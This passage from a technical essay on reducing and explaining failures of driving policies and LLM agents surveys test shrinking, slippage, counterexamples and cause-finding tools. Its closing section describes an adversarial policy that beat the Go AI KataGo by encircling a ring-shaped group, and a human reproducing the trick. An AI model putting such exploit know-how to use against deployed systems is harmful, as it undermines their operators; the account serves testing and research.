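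The recorded points also leave out the rover's speed, much as Foresee's clips left out the speeds of other vehicles.

### What the method leaves in

The search changes only where a test starts, so it keeps every event from that point to the failure. Suppose a lift failure at 17:05 depends on one passenger who arrived at 16:00 and another who arrived at 17:00. The shortest test the search can find still includes everyone who arrived in between. ddmin could remove them, but it would need many more decisions. Even the 16-run example from the previous section would take 480 runs at 30 runs per decision.

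The search can also miss a later starting point that still reproduces the failure. If a test starting at 14:00 doesn't reproduce the failure, the search moves earlier and never tries 15:00. This makes sense if starting later always makes the failure less likely, but the 14:00 test may not reproduce it just because the lifts begin in the wrong places.

### No significant difference does not mean the same

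Suppose the original test fails in 27 of 30 runs and a reduced version in 22 of 30. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.18, so the difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. This doesn't show that the two rates are equal, because a 95% confidence interval for the change in failure rate runs from a slight rise to a drop of about 35 percentage points.

A shrinker that compared each version with the previous one could go from 27 failures to 22 and then to 16 without finding a significant drop at either step. Valle and colleagues avoid this by comparing each version's failure rate with that of the original test. Their check for similar failures has the same weakness, because it treats a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence of similarity.

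They also mention a cut-off of 1.68 for the odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure in the two versions. The ratio for 27 failures against 22 is about 3.3, so applying the cut-off strictly would reject this reduction. It would also reject a version that failed in 25 of 30 runs, where the ratio is 1.8, even though a gap of two failures could easily be due to chance.

A better approach is to decide in advance how large a drop in the failure rate is acceptable, and to accept a reduction only if the data rule out a larger one. This takes many runs. If both versions fail 90% of the time, it takes about 140 runs of each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of 10 percentage points.

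Setting a required failure rate can greatly reduce the number of runs. Suppose the tester wants to keep scenes that fail at least 80% of the time and reject those that fail at most 20%. The shrinker can rerun a scene until failures outnumber passes by four, or passes outnumber failures by four. For scenes in either group, the chance of a wrong decision is at most 1 in 257, and a decision takes fewer than seven runs on average. Over 20 such decisions, the chance of any mistake is at most about 7.5%. A scene that fails half the time takes 16 runs on average and could be kept or rejected, but the tester accepts either result for failure rates between 20% and 80%.

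### Counterexamples to a bound on risk

Researchers who verify probabilistic systems mathematically also start from a required rate. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) expresses a safety requirement as an upper limit λ on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. If a Markov decision process exceeds this limit, a probabilistic counterexample is a smallest part of the process in which the probability is still above λ.

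Their requirement has to hold for every possible policy, which is too strict for testing one policy, since some policy could always drive into the truck. The tester can instead fix the policy, leaving only the randomness in the environment and any in the policy itself. The result is a Markov chain, as *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) explains.

Suppose the braking policy can meet three situations:

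| Situation | Chance of meeting it | Chance of a crash once there | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shadow delays braking | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| The cyclist wobbles | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| The road is clear | 50% | 2% | 1% |

The total risk is 31%. If the limit is 10%, either the shadow or the wobble alone is enough to exceed it, so there are two equally small counterexamples. If the limit is 25%, the counterexample has to include both. A single run can't show that the risk exceeds the limit, because each run either crashes or doesn't.

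In *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) define the reduced model as one that keeps some of the original states and sends every deleted transition to a harmless end state, so deletion can never raise the probability of a crash. A shrinker that deletes road users has no such guarantee, because they are part of the test case and removing one creates a different environment with different probabilities. For example, removing the slow van that was holding up a fast car could make a crash more likely.

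Funke and colleagues proved that finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete even for Markov chains without loops, although it is easy for tree-shaped ones. In their experiments on Markov chains, exact methods reached the 30-minute limit in almost every case, while an approximate method found fairly small counterexamples in a model with 15,875 states.

A developer may also find a list of states hard to interpret. *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) attaches labels to transitions and looks for the smallest set of labels that still allows a violation. If the labels stand for values of the model's variables, the result can show which speeds or distances are needed to exceed the limit.

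All these methods need the probability of every transition, which a tester working with CARLA doesn't have. Ji and Filieri group similar states into boxes and build a model by estimating the probabilities from an agent's runs. They then train the agent further on small counterexamples from this model. In preliminary experiments, this reduced safety violations during exploration by an average of 40.3% compared with standard learning algorithms. Any state the agent has found to be unsafe must belong to an unsafe box, even if some safe states end up there too. That suits training, but it can mislead someone debugging a policy. For example, at 20 metres per second, a box for gaps of 20 to 30 metres would combine states from which the car can still stop with states from which it can't.

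## Whether a minimal scenario shows the cause

Suppose a shrinker reduces a collision to a scene with only a truck and a cyclist, and the car still hits the truck in 29 of 30 runs. A developer will probably conclude that the cyclist made the car hit the truck. That conclusion combines three claims:

- The reduced scene fails.
- It fails in the same way as the original.
- What is left in the scene is the cause.

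The 30 runs are evidence only that the reduced scene fails. The oracle may not check enough to tell whether this is the same failure as the original, and the shrinker may never have made the comparisons needed to tell whether the cyclist is the cause.

In *Cause reduction*, Groce, Alipour and colleagues (2015) describe a test case as the cause of an effect, with some parts essential to that effect and others accidental. Delta debugging removes the accidental parts, but if the oracle checks only for a collision, the remaining parts may be essential to a different collision from the original one.

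### When shrinking changes the failure

Software testers call this drift slippage. MacIver (2019) names it as one of two basic problems in writing an oracle for a shrinker. The other is that the shrinker may try inputs on which the oracle is wrong, as happened in the braking example when the shrinker shortened the gap until no policy could stop.

Holmes, Groce and Alipour (2016), in *Mitigating (and Exploiting) Test Reduction Slippage*, formally define slippage as occurring when a test exposes a set of faults F and its reduced version exposes a different set F′. To measure how often this happens, they needed a program with known faults, so they made 82 faulty versions of a small Python program that keeps data in a sorted tree, combined the faults in pairs, and shrank 7,500 failing tests.

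Just over 8% of the tests slipped, but for some pairs of faults the rate reached 83%, so a tester who looked only at shrunk tests would rarely have seen one of the two faults. Holmes and colleagues suspect that slippage is usually towards faults that are easy to find, but they had no firm data on this.

The slippage rate also depends on the shrinker. In Mozilla's JavaScript engine, 3 of 113 tests slipped (2.7%), while an earlier study of the same engine estimated 23%. Holmes and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's much more aggressive shrinker. If they are right, a tester who switches to a more aggressive shrinker to get smaller scenes should check the results more carefully.

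They propose returning several reduced tests instead of one. Their blocking method removes some parts of the first reduced test from the original test. If the remaining test still fails, the method shrinks it to another reduced test, which must differ from the first because it lacks those parts. A simpler alternative runs ddmin ten times, trying the deletions in a different random order each time.

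On the tree program, blocking recovered the lost fault in 56% of slipped tests and took about seven times as long as a single reduction. Random reruns recovered it in 33% and took about ten times as long. Either is a long time if each test is a driving simulation. On the JavaScript engine, blocking recovered none of the three lost faults and random reruns recovered one. Blocking still found more faults overall than a single reduction, with an average of 1.34 per original test instead of one.

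### The same label for different failures

Testers of ordinary programs often assume that two failures with the same error message have the same cause. The oracle for a driving agent usually gives much less detail than an error message. For example, "collision" covers both a car that never noticed a cyclist and a car that noticed the cyclist but braked too late.

In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a new failure has the same label as the original but is a different failure. Their tool generates variations of a known failure so that engineers can later check whether an update has fixed the fault. It doesn't shrink failures, but like a shrinker, it has to determine whether the new failure is still the old one.

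The tool starts with failures that the fuzzer DriveFuzz found in Autoware, an open-source driving system. An LLM reads the evidence from each failure and describes a pattern, such as "another vehicle partly blocks the route, the car enters the area of conflict, and it doesn't slow down in time". An LLM then proposes changes to the weather, traffic or route that should preserve the pattern, and ordinary code turns them into runnable scenes. In the comparison method, the LLM received only a summary of the scene and the failure label. In one case, the original failure was a collision with a vehicle in the car's path, but the comparison method produced a red-light violation.

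Each method generated 180 scenes, from 30 original failures and six LLMs. Two doctoral students judged whether each scene preserved the original mechanism.

| Result | Bug2Scenario | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered some failure | 94 | 87 |
| Same mechanism, clearly confirmed | 65 (36.1%) | 53 (29.4%) |
| Same mechanism, confirmed or partly supported | 99 (55.0%) | 80 (44.4%) |

Bug2Scenario's gain of 6.7 percentage points in confirmed cases was not significant (p = 0.104). Including partly supported cases raised the gain to 10.6 points, which was significant (p = 0.011), but the test treated all 180 pairs of scenes as independent even though six came from each original failure. The students also judged the scenes against the pattern that the tool had extracted, which may have favoured the tool. For original failures that involved a collision, Bug2Scenario did slightly worse than the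 comparison method, with about 8 confirmed cases out of 72 against 11.

The gap between the first two rows matters more for shrinking. Even when the LLM was given the pattern, 29 of the 94 failing scenes lacked clear evidence of the original mechanism. When it was given only the label, 34 of 87 did. A shrinker that accepts any failure could therefore often lose the original mechanism, although deleting a parked car may disturb a scene less than an LLM's rewrite does. Some of these scenes may also have preserved the mechanism without enough evidence to confirm it.

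A shrinker could use such a pattern as a stricter oracle, rejecting a deletion if the car still crashed but no vehicle blocked its route. But the pattern may be wrong. If the developer requires every reduced scene to contain a blocked route, finding one in every scene is not evidence that it caused the crash.

### When either of two pedestrians is enough

A reduced scene may not show the cause even if it reproduces exactly the same failure. In a made-up case, a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when two pedestrians in dark coats step out side by side, 12 metres ahead. The car can stop in 6.25 metres, but the policy doesn't react to pedestrians in dark coats, so the car hits them both.

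Suppose a self-driving car causes a collision in a scene with one pedestrian on the left and one on the right. The shrinker removes the left pedestrian, and the car still hits the right one, so the deletion stands. When the shrinker then removes the right pedestrian, the car drives past safely, so it puts that pedestrian back. The final scene is 1-minimal, and it might lead a developer to check how the policy handles people who approach from the right. But the shrinker never tested the left pedestrian alone, so the scene doesn't show whether the side matters.

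In the original scene, either pedestrian was sufficient for a crash and neither was necessary, because removing just one would not have prevented it. The pedestrian on the right became necessary only after the shrinker removed the one on the left. If the shrinker had tried removing the right pedestrian first, the minimal scenario would have kept the left one, and the developer would be investigating the left side of the road.

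Searching for the smallest change that prevents the crash would have avoided this mistake, because the search would have to remove both pedestrians. But when a crash needs two things at once, such as the cyclist and the van in an earlier example, removing either one prevents it, so the smallest change would identify only one of them.

| | Either pedestrian is enough | Cyclist and van are both needed |
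|---|---|---|
| Smallest scenes that crash | Left pedestrian, or right pedestrian | Cyclist and van |
| Smallest removals that prevent the crash | Both pedestrians | Cyclist, or van |

Where a cell contains "or", a method that stops at its first answer finds only one of the alternatives. If adding a road user never prevents a crash, the two rows are linked, because a set of removals prevents the crash exactly when it includes at least one road user from every minimal crashing scene. A tester who has found all the minimal scenes can therefore work out the smallest removals without running more tests. The blocking method of Holmes and colleagues is one way to look for more of those scenes. If the pedestrian on the right were blocked, it would find the crash with the pedestrian on the left.

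Neither row records the pedestrians' coats. The shrinker could only keep or delete a pedestrian, so it never tested one in a light coat. Shrinking also doesn't reveal the effect of conditions it leaves fixed, such as low sun or a wet road, even if that effect is large.

### The smallest change that prevents an accident

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, look for the cause of a driving accident by trying to prevent it:

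1. They replay the accident in a simulator.
2. A genetic algorithm makes changes to the surroundings, such as moving a truck or turning off a traffic light, and looks for the smallest change that prevents the accident.
3. The tool compares the messages between the car's software modules in the original run and the safe run, to find the module where the two runs first diverge in a way that leads to the accident.
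4. It puts the surroundings back as they were and looks for the smallest change to that module's settings that prevents the accident.

It would be easy to prevent any accident by parking every car. ROCAS therefore requires the approach to the accident to stay almost the same. If A(t) is the state of the road users at time t in the original run and A′(t) is their state in the changed run, then

Σₜ ‖A(t) − A′(t)‖ < ε

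where the sum stops shortly before the accident and ε is a small number. When the tool changes the car's settings, the same condition applies to the car's own path.

In one group of accidents, Apollo hit a car moving at 0.98 metres per second. ROCAS found that it could prevent the accident either by speeding the other car up to 1.2 metres per second or by leaving the traffic unchanged and lowering one of Apollo's thresholds from 0.99 to 0.5. Apollo had been treating anything slower than 0.99 metres per second as stationary. A shrinker might have returned a scene with just the slow car, which would have helped, but the developer would still have had to find the threshold among Apollo's 1,114 settings.

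Feng and colleagues tested the tool on 144 accidents of 12 types. For all 12 types, it found an object that could be changed to prevent the accident, and for 10 it also found a responsible setting. In the other two, the driving system lacked an ability, such as avoiding vehicles that approach from the side, and changing the settings could not add it.

Changing a setting can prevent an accident that the setting didn't cause. In one type of accident, a car stopped suddenly because it had recognised the wrong traffic light. ROCAS prevented this by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so that the car would brake for a light or hazard only when its network was almost certain. The fault was presumably in how the network recognised lights, and the new threshold might well make the car run a red light. The researchers tested each changed configuration on a set of 200 altered runs, and each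 completed more of them than the original configuration did, but these runs differed only slightly from the ones they were based on. They say that ROCAS can help to tune a setting but not to fix it.

The tool also relies on the system having separate modules. If the policy is a single network, the tool can still identify the object that triggered the accident, but there is no module or setting to find.

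### Finding the part of the system that went wrong

Sometimes the scene is minimal from the start. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road, a shrinker would have had almost nothing to remove. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) summarises the official investigation. The car detected the pedestrian 5.2 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of what it had detected. Each change cleared the record of the pedestrian's movement, so the car predicted the wrong path.

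Their tool looks for this kind of cause by replacing one component's output with correct output from the simulator. If the crash disappears when every object is perceived correctly, the tool attributes it to perception. The tool has no perfect planner to swap in, so it attributes the crash to planning if correcting every other component doesn't prevent it. For components other than planning, the tool then searches for the last message from which correct output would still have prevented the crash.

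The tool identified the right component and the right message for all eight real bugs in the evaluation. But seven of the eight were in planning, so a tool that always output "planning" would have identified the right component for those seven. The tests with deliberately inserted faults are better evidence because they covered all five components. In these tests, the tool identified the right component every time and missed the right message only once, for a fault in the control component.

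Wan and colleagues assume that only one component is at fault. If perception misses one pedestrian and prediction misjudges another, correcting either component alone still leaves a collision, and the tool identifies neither as the cause. If the crash needs both errors, the tool attributes it to perception, because it tests perception first. The researchers argue that two independent faults in one crash are very unlikely, given that the best self-driving cars travel about 18,000 miles between interventions by a human driver. That may be true of ordinary driving, but a fuzzer searches for scenes in which several things go wrong together.

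Accidents can't always be rerun, so *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) works from recordings alone. It first cuts the parts that seem unrelated to the accident, which removes 62% of the frames before the accident and keeps 94% of the critical ones. It then compares the car's predictions and plans with what the other road users did. If the car planned to pass in front of a van but the recording shows that the van was already there, the tool reports a wrong prediction.

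ACAV reported at least one "causal event" in 103 of 110 accidents. In all 103, one of these events was the car going out of control. Sun and colleagues explain that every accident in the set happened in rain or snow. Skidding may have contributed to all of them, or the car may skid just as often on wet roads without hitting anything. Rerunning the same scenes on a dry road could show which is true, but a recording can't.

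In a further 1,206 accidents with deliberately inserted faults, ACAV correctly identified 96% of the prediction faults and 86% of the planning faults. For this test, the researchers counted the longest-lasting event as the main cause. This rule works better for a fault that is active throughout the run than for a single bad decision half a second before the impact.

### Keeping the suspected trigger and changing the rest

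A shrinker removes everything that isn't needed to reproduce one failure. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead test LLM agents by keeping the condition they suspect and changing everything around it.

Suppose an agent adds up the figures in a spreadsheet and stops without saving the report it was asked for. An LLM reads the record of the run and proposes, as an explanation, that the agent stops once it finishes a calculation, even though the task also requires a file. ProbeAgent then builds new tasks, called siblings, in which the same mistake could happen. One sibling might ask the agent to query a database and save the result in a different format. The same agent attempts each sibling, and an LLM judges whether the agent repeats the mistake. Getting the sum wrong, or trying and failing to save the file, counts as a different mistake.

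If the agent has attempted m siblings and the mistake appeared in ρ of them, ProbeAgent counts the error as recurrent when

m ≥ 3 and ρ / m ≥ 2/3

Huang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model and harness, starting from tasks in 10 benchmarks. They collected 1,244 failures, grouped them by cause, and produced 536 descriptions of how the agents fail. They had time and budget to test only 119 of 239 proposed explanations on siblings:

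| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings | 20 |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| Recurred in none | 48 |
| Too few siblings to judge | 25 |

Twenty explanations passed, or 17% of those tested and 21% of the 94 with enough siblings. About half of those 94 didn't recur. Each of these explanations had seemed reasonable to an LLM that had read the whole run, so developers have reason to be wary of any explanation based on a single failure, including one suggested by a shrunken scene.

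An explanation that doesn't recur may still be correct for the original run. The agent may make that mistake only occasionally, or the new task may have left out something that mattered. The rule is also easier to pass than it looks, because ProbeAgent normally runs each sibling three times and counts the mistake if it appears at least once. A mistake that happens in 30% of runs would appear in about 66% of siblings (1 − 0.7³), and the explanation would pass a test with three siblings about 73% of the time.

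A bigger gap is that the siblings all contain the suspected trigger. If an agent often forgets its last step, whatever that step is, the mistake will recur in tasks that ask for a file, and ProbeAgent will appear to confirm that files are the problem. The tester also needs similar tasks without the trigger. In the pedestrian example, the tester would vary the street, the speed and the side of the road, and run each scene once with a dark coat and once with a light one. If the car hits the pedestrian in 18 of 20 scenes with a dark coat and 1 of 20 with a light one, that is much stronger evidence that the coat is the cause than any single minimal scene could give.

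Most of the 536 descriptions have less support than the 20 explanations that passed. The researchers originally had 565 groups, 361 of which contained only one failure, and they dropped 29 groups that they couldn't describe clearly. Only 161 groups had any link to a sibling test. The descriptions do seem accurate. Two people compared 30 failures with their descriptions. One accepted 28 and the other accepted 26, and each correctly rejected 25 of 30 similar descriptions that belonged to other failures. But they checked whether a description fitted the record, which someone can do without knowing why the agent failed.

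### Whether people understand the result

Papers on shrinking and explanation often call their results human-interpretable. A scene with two road users is certainly easier to read than one with thirty, but researchers have to test on people whether the reader can then predict what the policy will do.

Some results are encouraging. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that takes an image from an Atari game and generates a similar one in which the agent would choose a different action. This resembles the search in ROCAS, but for one decision instead of a whole accident. People with no expertise in machine learning were better at spotting a flawed agent when they saw these images than when they saw real game images or no explanation.

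People did poorly in other studies. In one, they picked the right behaviour 36.4% of the time, when guessing would have given 33.3%. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of rules written in temporal logic would keep an agent safe and let it finish a game of capture the flag. The answers were right only 45% of the time on average. People tended to approve rules that didn't work, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

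The Atari and logic studies didn't use shrunken failures, so people might do better with a two-vehicle traffic scene. But the studies are a good reason not to assume that people understand a scene because it is small. Developers could check their understanding by writing down what they expect the policy to do in ten new scenes before running them.

The best example of people understanding a learned agent's weakness comes from the board game Go, and it didn't involve a shrinker. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games, mostly with one trick. It let KataGo build a group of stones in a large ring, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond until it was too late to save the group.

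The failing inputs were entire games of hundreds of moves. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied them and worked out the strategy. Pelrine then used it to win 14 of 15 games against a strong program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play. The strategy also worked against other Go programs.

Delta debugging would have worked poorly on those games, because deleting one move changes whose turn it is and can make later moves illegal. Shrinking a single board position instead would have left particular stones on particular points, but the trick still works when the ring is in a different place and has a different shape. Pelrine had to recognise what the games had in common, and tested that understanding by reproducing the failure in new games against an opponent that was free to respond.
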